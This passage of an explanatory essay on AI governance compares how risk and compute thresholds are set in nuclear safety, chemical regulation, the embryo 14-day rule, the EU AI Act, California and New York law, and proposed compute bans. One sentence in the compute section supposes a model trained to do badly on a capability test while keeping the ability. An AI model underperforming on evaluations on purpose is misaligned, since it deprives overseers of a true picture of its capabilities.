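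The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which took over nuclear licensing from HSE, says its accident targets are not legal limits and come partly from arguments made at public inquiries (ONR guidance). The taskforce found that in 2006 the regulator lowered some of its targets for normal operation because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had hardly changed. This is a kind of slippery slope towards strictness, in which each improvement makes the next one look like the normal standard, even if the benefit is tiny.

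The government promised that an expert panel would define "tolerable" and "broadly acceptable" risk for the nuclear industry and report by June 2026. The government ruled out changing the legal dose limits or the assumption that risk rises in proportion to dose. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* suggests that risks which might now stop a licence application could become acceptable. If so, a plant could become acceptable even though the estimate of how many people it would harm had not changed.

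### One in a million

American chemical regulators also use one in a million, but they arrived at it differently. In 1961 Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan, of the National Cancer Institute, wanted a way to decide when a dose of a cancer-causing chemical was safe enough. No test on a few hundred animals could detect a very small risk, so they proposed calculating the dose at which the risk would be below 1 in 100 million. They called this "virtual safety" and acknowledged that other arbitrary definitions were possible.

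In 1973 the Food and Drug Administration proposed the same figure for traces of animal drugs in meat. Four years later it switched to one in a million, because it thought the stricter figure would restrict useful drugs while doing little to protect health. Other agencies then applied one in a million to other hazards, such as polluted land.

Kathryn Kelly traced this history in *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (1991) and found that agencies using the number could not explain where it came from. Kelly also argued that they had changed its meaning. The Food and Drug Administration had meant a risk so close to zero that regulators could ignore it, but people began to treat any higher risk as unacceptable, which doesn't follow. In practice, agencies often tolerated higher risks. Curtis Travis and colleagues reviewed 132 federal decisions in 1987 and found that agencies rarely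 acted on risks below 1 in 10,000 when few people faced them.

The American and British figures of one in a million are different standards. The American figure usually covers a lifetime of about 70 years, which makes it about 1 in 70 million per year. HSE's figure covers a single year, which adds up to about 1 in 14,000 over 70 years. The American estimates are also deliberately pessimistic. According to an Open University course, one in a million is an upper bound, and the true risk could be zero.

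A number can be a good limit even if it was first chosen without good reason. HSE's comparison with electrocution gives some reason to think that most people would not worry about a yearly risk of one in a million, though it doesn't justify choosing that number over one in 800,000. The limits in HSE's framework are all powers of ten, which suits such rough estimates and makes the limits easy for regulators to remember and copy. One in a million has become a focal point, like the 14-day limit.

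### What the method needs

The Warnock committee could not have used this method, because it works only if people agree on what counts as harm. Everyone agrees that it is bad for a worker to die of cancer, so they can debate how likely it is and how much to spend preventing it. Embryo researchers destroy every embryo they study, so the probability is not in doubt. But if they use 500 embryos a year, someone who thinks embryos are persons counts 500 deaths, while someone who thinks early embryos don't matter counts none.

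The agreement about nuclear power is only partial. HSE accepted that people can view the same probability of death differently, because some deaths frighten them more or because they have less choice about the risk. The people who bear a risk also often don't benefit from it. France's state electricity company dealt with this by giving people near its nuclear stations cheaper electricity. These disagreements make it harder to choose a number, but everyone still counts the same deaths.

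The method also needs data. Engineers can estimate the chance of a nuclear accident partly from how often pumps and valves have failed before. The Warnock committee had no comparable data for estimating the chance that allowing some research would lead to something worse, or how many miscarriages an extra week of research might prevent.

This approach would suit the part of the embryo debate that concerns pain. People who agree that causing pain is wrong could estimate the chance that a fetus of a given age feels pain, and forbid research once that chance exceeds, say, 1 in 1,000. But like any limit based on sentience, this limit would fall long after day 14.

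### Risk thresholds for AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed using this method for the most capable AI systems. It defined a risk threshold as a combination of a probability and a severity. One threshold might be that a new system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Limits on training compute or on what a system can do are easier to apply, but they are only proxies for harm.

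A risk threshold has two main advantages over these proxies. It lets companies treat different dangers consistently, whereas a company that sets separate limits on hacking and biological skills may unknowingly accept far more risk from one than the other. It also makes the company decide how much risk is too much before it knows how much there is. A company that decides afterwards has a strong incentive to accept whatever risk it found.

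Even so, Koessler and colleagues do not think risk estimates alone should determine whether a company may build or release a system. The risks are hard to estimate because there have been few accidents to learn from, the worst ones would be rare and unprecedented, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know most about their systems, and governments, which know more about terrorists and criminals. A strict threshold would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to ask separate assessors about each stage of a possible biological attack, so that no single person controls the final figure.

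The nuclear industry faced a small version of this problem in the 1990s. HSE would not accept a claim that safety software failed less than about once in every 10,000 times it was needed, because programmers could not test every possible input. It required a simpler backup without software. Modern AI systems are much harder to test than a reactor shutdown program, so an estimate of one in a million for a serious AI accident would deserve more suspicion than the same estimate for a power station.

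Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose limits on what a system can do, and rely mainly on those limits for decisions. A company could also adopt a rule that it must tell its board or a regulator, or carry out more tests, if its risk estimate exceeds the threshold. As risk estimates improve, companies could give them more weight in their decisions.

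Basing limits on acceptable risk seems sensible, but somebody still has to choose the thresholds. Copying other industries would not help much, because their limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The baseline for measuring AI risk also matters, because if each company counts only the risk it adds to what competitors' systems already cause, each can justify a dangerous release by pointing to the others.

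Later work has mostly treated risk estimates as secondary. Companies that follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) define levels of risk by what their models can do, and may add estimates of risk. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Siméon Campos and colleagues go further and propose that developers first state how much risk they will tolerate, then derive their other limits from that.

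Researchers have also begun to produce the estimates needed to set such thresholds. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology and security experts how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. The median answer was 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The increase of 1.2 percentage points is 120 times the yearly risk that British regulators called unacceptable for accidents killing 1,000 people in the transport of dangerous goods. With safeguards, the experts' estimate fell to 0.4 per cent.

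If these figures are roughly right, AI companies would need strong safeguards to meet any threshold like those in other industries. But the figures are opinions about an event with almost no precedent. Most of the experts also expected AI to reach that score only after 2030, although a model had already reached it.

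## Computing thresholds in AI law

Koessler and colleagues wanted AI companies to base most decisions on what their systems can do, with estimates of risk as a check. Lawmakers have mostly relied on training compute, which is easier to count. It is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Each FLOP is a single calculation with decimal numbers. Under current laws, a company may train a model of any size, but it has extra duties above a certain number of FLOP. The two main thresholds are 10²⁵ (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) and 10²⁶, which is ten times larger.

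### Estimating training compute

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

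training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommend this formula for large models that use all their parameters for every token, such as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token. Both companies let anyone download their models and published the figures below.

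| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute | Share of 10²⁵ | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% | 38% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | About 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 59% | 6% |

Llama is above the lower threshold but below the higher one, and Kimi is below both. Using all of Kimi's trillion parameters in the formula would give 1.8 × 10²⁶, which would wrongly place it above both.

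Companies can also estimate computation from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds each ran, their top speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. Meta reported about 30.8 million chip-hours for Llama, on chips that can do 989 trillion operations a second and ran at roughly 40 per cent of that speed. This gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about 16 per cent more than the formula gives.

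The Commission accepts any method that a company believes is accurate to within 30 per cent of its estimate. A company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ may therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵. If the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the model could be on either side of the 10²⁵ threshold. An estimate of computation is thus much less precise than a count of days.

People also disagree about which computing to count. The Commission includes almost all computing that contributes to a model's abilities. If a company uses a model to write 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computing for all 100. It does not have to count safety tests, failed experiments, or, in a technique called distillation, the training of a larger "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from. So a company could use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a teacher that it never releases,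 then use a tenth as much to train a smaller model on the teacher's outputs. The smaller model might have much of the teacher's ability and still be below the threshold.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommended counting only the computing used in pre-training, the main run in which a model learns from general data. Later refinements usually added about 1 per cent, and measuring again after each one would be a burden. That was reasonable in 2024, but companies have since put much more computing into the later stages of training, so leaving them out would now miss more of the total.

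### What each number triggers

| Rule | Number | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the Commission reads it | 10²³, for models that generate language, images or video | Technical documents, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notice to the Commission, evaluations, reduction of risks, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties apply since August 2025 |
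| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | A public report on each new model and reports of serious incidents; a published safety framework if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
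| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶ | Similar duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The European Union amended the AI Act this year and postponed some of its rules, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the duties for general-purpose models did not change. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these duties, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

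Under the Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act's main threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and a model trained with more than that is presumed to have such capabilities. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan large training runs in advance, they may have to give notice before training begins.

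The threshold also affects companies that modify somebody else's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company takes on duties of its own if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A company can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to show, for example with actual or forecast test results, that its model is not among the most advanced. It can't argue that its safety measures have removed the danger, because the Commission treats those measures as part of what the law requires. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case and end if it accepts the argument, but the company must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

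The Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk category when its training compute is below 10²⁵. It may act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, and it considers factors such as the model's abilities and number of users. It can also change the threshold or add other tests through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. It has not changed the number so far, and its *General FAQ* still gives it as 10²⁵.

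In the United States, President Biden's order of October 2023 was the first to use a compute threshold. President Trump revoked it on returning to office. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because he thought focusing on the largest models could give people a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold but mostly requires companies to publish information and report incidents.

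### Why 10²⁵ and 10²⁶?

The reasons for choosing these particular numbers are much weaker than the reasons for using compute at all. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the 10²⁵ threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, and that training one then cost tens of millions of euros. Only a handful of companies were making such models. These facts support a threshold near the top of the range in 2024, but they would also support 7 × 10²⁴ or 2 × 10²⁵.

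The American order gave no reason for 10²⁶. According to Heim and Koessler, the threshold was designed to capture future models, and nobody had officially reported one that large by July 2024. California and New York probably took the number from the order. By the time they legislated, models of that size existed, so a threshold that had been above the most advanced models now fell among them.

The Commission gave a fuller explanation for 10²³, its guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose. The AI Act's preamble suggests that models with at least a billion parameters should count if they learn from enough data. The Commission therefore estimated the training compute of eight models with roughly a billion parameters, and found values from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³. It had consulted on a lower threshold, but raised it after deciding that the smallest examples came from academic and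 non-profit groups and were unrepresentative. These estimates are good evidence for a threshold near 10²³. They also show why the Commission preferred compute to parameter count, since the model with the most parameters of the eight used the least compute.

All these numbers are powers of ten, like the limits in the nuclear regulator's framework. Moving from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ is a tenfold increase, equivalent to raising the embryo limit from 14 days to 140. Legislators therefore need a good reason for the exponent, even if they don't need one for choosing 10²⁵ over 1.2 × 10²⁵.

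Heim and Koessler suggest choosing the exponent according to which models a regulator needs to see. In 2024, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have covered only models beyond the frontier, whose abilities nobody yet knew. One of 10²⁵ would also have covered the frontier itself, so that governments could check companies' claims about existing models. One of 10²⁴ would have added a margin of safety, but it would have burdened many companies whose models later turned out to be harmless. Each choice was defensible, depending on how worried someone was about that year's models.

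A legislature can also exempt universities and small firms by setting the threshold higher than they can afford to reach. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million at 10²⁶. But the computing that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $7 million after seven years. The legislature would need to raise the threshold regularly to keep these groups exempt.

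### The case for using compute

Heim and Koessler's argument for compute starts from scaling laws, the measured relationships between the computing used to train a model and how well it performs. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting text falls by about 11 per cent each time training compute rises tenfold. Models that predict text better can usually do more, which makes them more useful to criminals and more damaging when they fail.

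Each link in this chain is only a loose correlation. If the correlations between compute and prediction, prediction and ability, and ability and risk were each 0.8, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5 (assuming nothing else connected them). Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, but defend it because the better measures are unavailable when a regulator first needs them. A company has to plan its training compute before it orders the chips, but nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists.

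Compute is also hard to reduce without making the model worse. A company could train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the ability the test is meant to detect, but using a tenth of the compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. This argument is less convincing close to the threshold. By Kaplan's estimate, using 20 per cent less compute raises a model's error by only about 1 per cent, so a company could stop just below 10²⁵ and lose very little performance. This matters less than it seems, because a model just below the threshold is about as risky as one just above it, and the law had to set the threshold at some number.

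The remaining advantage of a compute threshold is that outsiders can check whether a company has crossed it. The firms that rent out computing power know how much their customers use, and could confirm a company's figure without seeing its data or designs. This is not yet common practice. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several organisations complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the European Union to build the capacity to verify claims about compute. Inspecting AI companies would be harder than inspecting embryo laboratories, because it would require access to data centres that may be in another country, rather than just dated records.

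*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, takes a more cautious view. It calls useful thresholds "pragmatic compromises" between what should concern regulators and what can be measured. A threshold could depend on the developer's size, the cost of training, the model's performance on tests, or its effect on the public, such as its number of users. The choice should depend on the law's purpose. For example, lawmakers should exempt small businesses if they want to protect start-ups, or test models for hacking skills if they want to prevent cyberattacks.

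A threshold based on user numbers can't trigger precautions during training, because nobody knows how many users a model will have until the company releases it. If companies alone decide whether a law covers them, many may decide that it doesn't, as happened with an earlier New York law on AI. Compute largely avoids both problems, and Bommasani and colleagues concluded that it may work best as a first filter but should not be the only test.

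They also warned against thresholds based on a company's general size, since small firms such as DeepSeek can build influential models. SB 53 partly departs from this advice. A developer with revenue of $400 million that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a report on the model, but not a safety framework.

### The objections

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Better data and training methods let small models outperform much larger ones, and techniques applied after the main training run can make a model much more capable with little extra computing. She also found no good evidence for setting the threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ in particular.

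The two models in the first table illustrate her point. Kimi K2.5 is far more capable than Llama 3.1 405B, and in Moonshot's own tests it beat leading American models on some tasks. Yet Llama used more than six times as much compute. A company releasing a model exactly like Llama today would have to notify the Commission, but one releasing a model like Kimi probably would not.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what the thresholds are for. Under the European and American rules, compute was used to select models for closer examination, and later tests were meant to show how dangerous each one is. They also argued that better training methods weaken the proxy only gradually, so governments have time to adjust it.

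The reply answers the complaint that compute is an imperfect measure of risk, because a filter doesn't need to be perfect. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about small models. If a filter wrongly stops a harmless model, later tests can correct the mistake, but a dangerous model that it lets through may never be tested.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, cites research estimating that better methods have the same effect as doubling the compute about every nine months. At that rate, a level of ability that once required 10²⁶ FLOP would require 10²⁵ after two and a half years.

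A later objection is that compute thresholds leave out the computing a model uses after training. Since late 2024, companies have sold models that work through a problem at length before answering, or try many answers and choose the best. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that an ability which takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ in one that does more computing on each question. None of the thresholds Ansari examined counts this extra computing. Heim and Koessler had expected improvements after pre-training to be too small to make up for a hundredfold difference in compute.

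Defenders of the thresholds could argue that extra computation at the time of use costs money on every question, which limits how many people can afford it. This gives some protection against widespread misuse, but little against a wealthy group that needs to solve one dangerous problem. A better argument is that companies training the largest models also benefit from these techniques, so the largest models may still be the most capable at any given time. Ansari accepts compute as a useful early check for models that may be highly capable, but thinks governments also need rules on how companies run models after training.

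This answer works less well for distillation, which is meant to give a small model the abilities of a large one. New York's legislature tried to address distillation in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a larger one at a cost of more than $5 million.

### How many models the thresholds will cover

A fixed threshold covers more models each year as companies spend more on training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will be covered.

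They began by estimating how fast the total computing available for AI would grow. They averaged two annual rates, 3.4-fold from one analysis and 6.3-fold from the growth in training compute between 2017 and 2023, giving the lower rate three times as much weight. The result was about 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that 40 per cent of the total would go into training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.

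Kumar and Manning next divided this computing among models of different sizes. In data on 296 notable models, the division followed a regular pattern. Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90 per cent of all training compute in 2023, and those in the next tenfold band down used about 9 per cent. Kumar and Manning assumed that this pattern would continue and that the largest model would use between 5 and 50 per cent of the total. They then filled each band with simulated models until its share ran out, and repeated this many times with different assumptions.

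| Threshold | Public models in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest | Not given | 14 to 16 new models each year | 6 to 35 |

The ranges cover only the uncertainty included in the simulation. The data leave out many less notable models, so the true numbers may be higher, especially well below the frontier. However, some models will never be sold in Europe or America, so the laws won't apply to them. The forecast also assumes that patterns from before 2024 continue, although companies have since changed how they use computing. The forecast is better evidence that the numbers will rise several-fold than that they will reach any particular total.

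Even so, the forecast suggests that the European threshold will cover too many models. The AI Act is supposed to single out the most advanced ones, and some of the 165 will not be among them.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

The threshold in the last row of the table moves with the frontier. The number of models it covers stays steady because the largest model and the total grow together. Suppose the largest model takes 20 per cent of all training compute, and the models within a factor of ten of it average 6 per cent each and take 90 per cent together. There are then 15 of them. If everyone doubles their spending, each model is twice as large and there are still 15.

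A moving threshold fits the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares each model with the most advanced ones. The Commission says it doesn't read this definition as a fixed level of ability, and Heim and Koessler conclude that the threshold should rise with the frontier. Until the Commission raises it, companies can use the rebuttal procedure to get older or weaker kinds of model excluded one at a time. This is a slow way to update the threshold, and it puts the work on companies whose models raise little concern.

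But a threshold that rises with the largest training run is unsuitable if the concern is a particular danger, such as help with making a biological weapon. A model that can give such help doesn't become safer because a competitor has trained a larger one. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run. If the largest run is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a model trained with 10²⁶ is covered. If another company then completes a run of 2 × 10²⁷, the threshold rises to 2 × 10²⁶ and the first model is no longer covered. Companies would also need to know the size of their competitors' largest runs, which is often secret.

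The two aims lead to very different thresholds. Suppose a legislature chose 10²⁵ in 2024. To keep covering the same level of ability, it would have to lower the threshold to about 10²³ by 2029, if training methods kept improving at the rate given above. To keep covering only the frontier, it would have to raise the threshold about fourfold a year, to roughly 10²⁸ by 2029, about 100,000 times the threshold for the first aim.

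Heim and Koessler think the right path probably lies between these extremes. Society may learn to cope with a given level of AI ability, for instance by using AI to find and fix security flaws before criminals exploit them. Regulators may learn that some models are less dangerous than they feared. Either would justify a higher threshold than one set to capture a constant level of ability. A lower threshold would also cover more and more small organisations as computing became cheaper, until the rules were too burdensome to enforce.

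No formula can settle this, so somebody has to review the number. In Europe, the Commission can change it without a new Act. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Under both arrangements, the number is provisional from the start. Companies therefore can't claim they were promised a fixed threshold, and nobody has to defend 10²⁵ as a permanent boundary between safe and dangerous models.

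### How much error can a filter tolerate?

How accurate a threshold needs to be depends on what it triggers. The following figures are invented. A country sees 200 new models a year, ten of which are dangerous. Checking a model prevents the harm it would have done, and each unchecked dangerous model causes €500 million of damage on average. The last two columns add this damage to the cost of unnecessary checks.

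| Threshold | Models checked | Dangerous models missed | Unnecessary checks | Total cost at €2 million a check | Total cost at €10 million a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 150 | 0 | 140 | €280 million | €1,400 million |
| 10²⁵ | 40 | 1 | 31 | €562 million | €810 million |
| 10²⁶ | 8 | 5 | 3 | €2,506 million | €2,530 million |

The lowest threshold does best when checks are cheap, even though 93 per cent of the models it covers are harmless, and 10²⁵ does best when checks are expensive. With expensive checks, 10²⁶ would do best if a missed model did only €20 million of damage. Many false alarms are therefore acceptable in an initial filter if the duties it triggers are light, but few misses are acceptable if the harm is large. A ban at the same threshold would need to be far more accurate, because it would stop all the harmless models it covered.

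This agrees with Heim and Koessler's advice that a crude measure should trigger only inexpensive duties and that stricter duties should have a higher threshold. The laws don't quite follow this advice, since Europe has the lower threshold and the heavier duties, while the American order mainly required reports and set its threshold ten times higher. Europe's right of rebuttal reduces the burden of false alarms, and companies can do less extensive evaluations for models that pose little risk. Still, the case for 10²⁵ would be stronger if crossing it led first to a notification and a short set of tests, with the other duties depending on the results.

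False alarms also use up regulators' time. An office that can examine 20 models properly in a year would do its job worse if it received 60 notifications and gave each one a third of the attention. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is roughly right, the Commission will have to raise the threshold, hire more staff or find a quick way to set aside ordinary models.

Misses, meaning dangerous models that fall below the threshold, are harder to deal with because nobody sees them at the time. The European Commission has a partial remedy: it can designate a dangerous model that used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, once somebody has noticed it. California's SB 53 has no equivalent. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP turned out to be dangerous, its developer would have no duties under SB 53 unless the legislature changed the definition.

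## Proposed limits on how capable AI may become

A company that crosses one of the compute thresholds now in force may keep training if it meets extra duties. Some people want stricter limits that would stop companies from building the most capable systems at all. Such limits resemble the 14-day rule more closely than the European or Californian laws do.

The simplest proposal sets no numerical limit. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to ban companies from ever building "superintelligence". According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), their summary defines it as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that is capable enough to dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the government. This definition is close to what people fear,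 but it is too vague for a company to know when to stop. If matching people at any mental task counts, the ban would cover existing models, because AI systems already beat almost everyone in mathematics competitions. If a system has to match them at every task, the ban might take effect long after it had become dangerous. Other proposals therefore rely on something easier to measure, usually training compute.

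### A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants to halt the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely. It has drafted an international agreement with these limits:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No need to declare the training run |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers must declare the run and get approval; officials monitor it and may pause it |
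| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

People could keep using models that existed when the agreement began, however large. Governments could exempt some work, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and change the numerical limits.

The main limit, 10²⁴ FLOP per training run, is strict. A run of that size costs only about $1 million. Kimi K2.5 took about six times as much compute and Llama 3.1 405B about 38 times as much, so the agreement would have banned training either model.

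MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the reasons. The institute would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can test a system until somebody has trained it, and by then it may be impossible to contain. The case for a low number goes roughly like this:

1. With enough training compute, somebody could build a superintelligence, which would risk catastrophe.
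2. Nobody knows how much compute is enough.
3. The best existing models may already be close to some dangerous abilities.
4. When a catastrophe may be close and nobody knows how close, people should stop well short of it.
5. So the limit should be far below the compute used for the best existing models.

Premise 2 is well supported. Scaling laws forecast how accurately a model will predict text, but not whether it could, say, run a research laboratory. They also hold only if training methods and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly. For premise 3, MIRI cites AI companies' statements that they can't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological weapons.

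Premise 4 is more debatable. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, when the right decision is to brake hard. But a driver loses very little by braking, whereas a ban could deprive the world of useful medicines and tools, as MIRI accepts. The comparison also doesn't justify stopping at 10²⁴ FLOP rather than 10²³, since a driver who can't see the cliff doesn't know that any particular distance is safe. MIRI admits it is gambling that 10²⁴ FLOP would not be enough to build a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement begins.

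Another of the institute's reasons, the time needed to reach an agreement, does help to narrow the range. The institute expects this to take one or two years, and cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. By the time the agreement began, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what now takes three to nine times as much. But the largest models used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, over a hundred times the proposed limit. The delay explains at most a factor of nine, and the rest is a safety margin whose size is a matter of judgement.

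The lower number, 10²², has a more practical basis. It is high enough that hobbyists and people doing other kinds of computing would not cross it by accident. Inspectors would check that developers training above it used only methods from before the agreement, and the agreement would also restrict research into new methods. The plan depends on these restrictions, because if they failed and methods kept improving threefold a year, after about four years an undeclared run of 10²² FLOP could achieve what once took 10²⁴.

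Low limits are also harder to enforce. The agreement would monitor groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a threshold that MIRI concedes is probably too low to monitor reliably. Sixteen H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, long enough that someone might notice, but only about a week to reach 10²².

### A thousandfold disagreement

Other groups have proposed much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals that include a ban: the MIRI agreement, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, and the plan for a "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues.

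| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Computing speed banned above |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

The highest proposed threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. At the prices behind MIRI's estimate, that is the difference between a $1 million training run and a $1 billion one. Two of the proposals would not require a licence until training reached ten times the level at which MIRI would ban it.

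Part of this gap is misleading, because each number is meant to apply alongside other rules. A computer running at Miotti's maximum speed would need more than three years to perform 10²⁷ operations, while one running at Aguirre's would need less than four months. So the same ban on training is stricter in practice in *A Narrow Path* than in *Keep the Future Human*.

The proposed limits differ too widely for the disagreement to be about measurement. If there were good evidence of how much compute a dangerous system needs, people with similar fears should propose much closer limits. The numbers seem to depend mainly on how much uncertainty each group wants to allow for and how much AI development it is willing to give up. When Miotti and Aguirre proposed a limit of 10²⁷ in 2025, it was probably above the compute used for any public model, so it left the industry some room to grow, while MIRI's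 limit would have required developers to use less compute than they already did.

Some of the numbers may also come from earlier rules. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe 10²⁵ as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite as the ceiling above which models get closer scrutiny. The European Union chose it to identify the most advanced models of 2024, which justifies examining larger models but not banning them. Familiarity may still help governments that want a ban near that level agree on a number, as it did with 14 days.

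Some of the four limits may be better than others. If danger began at 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, only the two lower limits would prevent it. But nobody can yet say where danger begins, so a government choosing among the limits would mostly be choosing how cautious to be.

### Company safety frameworks

AI companies have generally preferred capability thresholds, which depend on what a system can do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. Many have since published safety frameworks that name dangerous abilities and set out what the company will do if a model has them.

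The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework contained two quite different kinds of definition. A model reached the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it could give people with a basic technical background meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. A model reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it could fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be that, for several months, progress equal to a new generation of models took a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

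At the High level, OpenAI required safeguards before release. At the Critical level, it said it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The High threshold was therefore a trigger for safeguards, while the Critical threshold was a prohibition that the company could lift. The 14-day rule has no such exception, so a laboratory can't culture an embryo for longer by adding safeguards.

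The definition for biology does not specify how much help is "meaningful". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most company thresholds have this problem. A phrase such as "meaningful uplift" identifies a real danger but is too vague to enforce consistently. The definition for self-improvement includes a number, but someone still has to decide what counts as a generation of progress.

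A company that sets its own threshold can also change the threshold and decide whether it has crossed it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should not leave these decisions to the industry, because companies may tolerate more risk than the public would. It cites a survey of AI experts in which 51 to 78 per cent, depending on the risk, agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

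### From a feared harm to a required action

Turning a fear into a capability threshold takes several steps. The table follows one invented example.

| Step | Example | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
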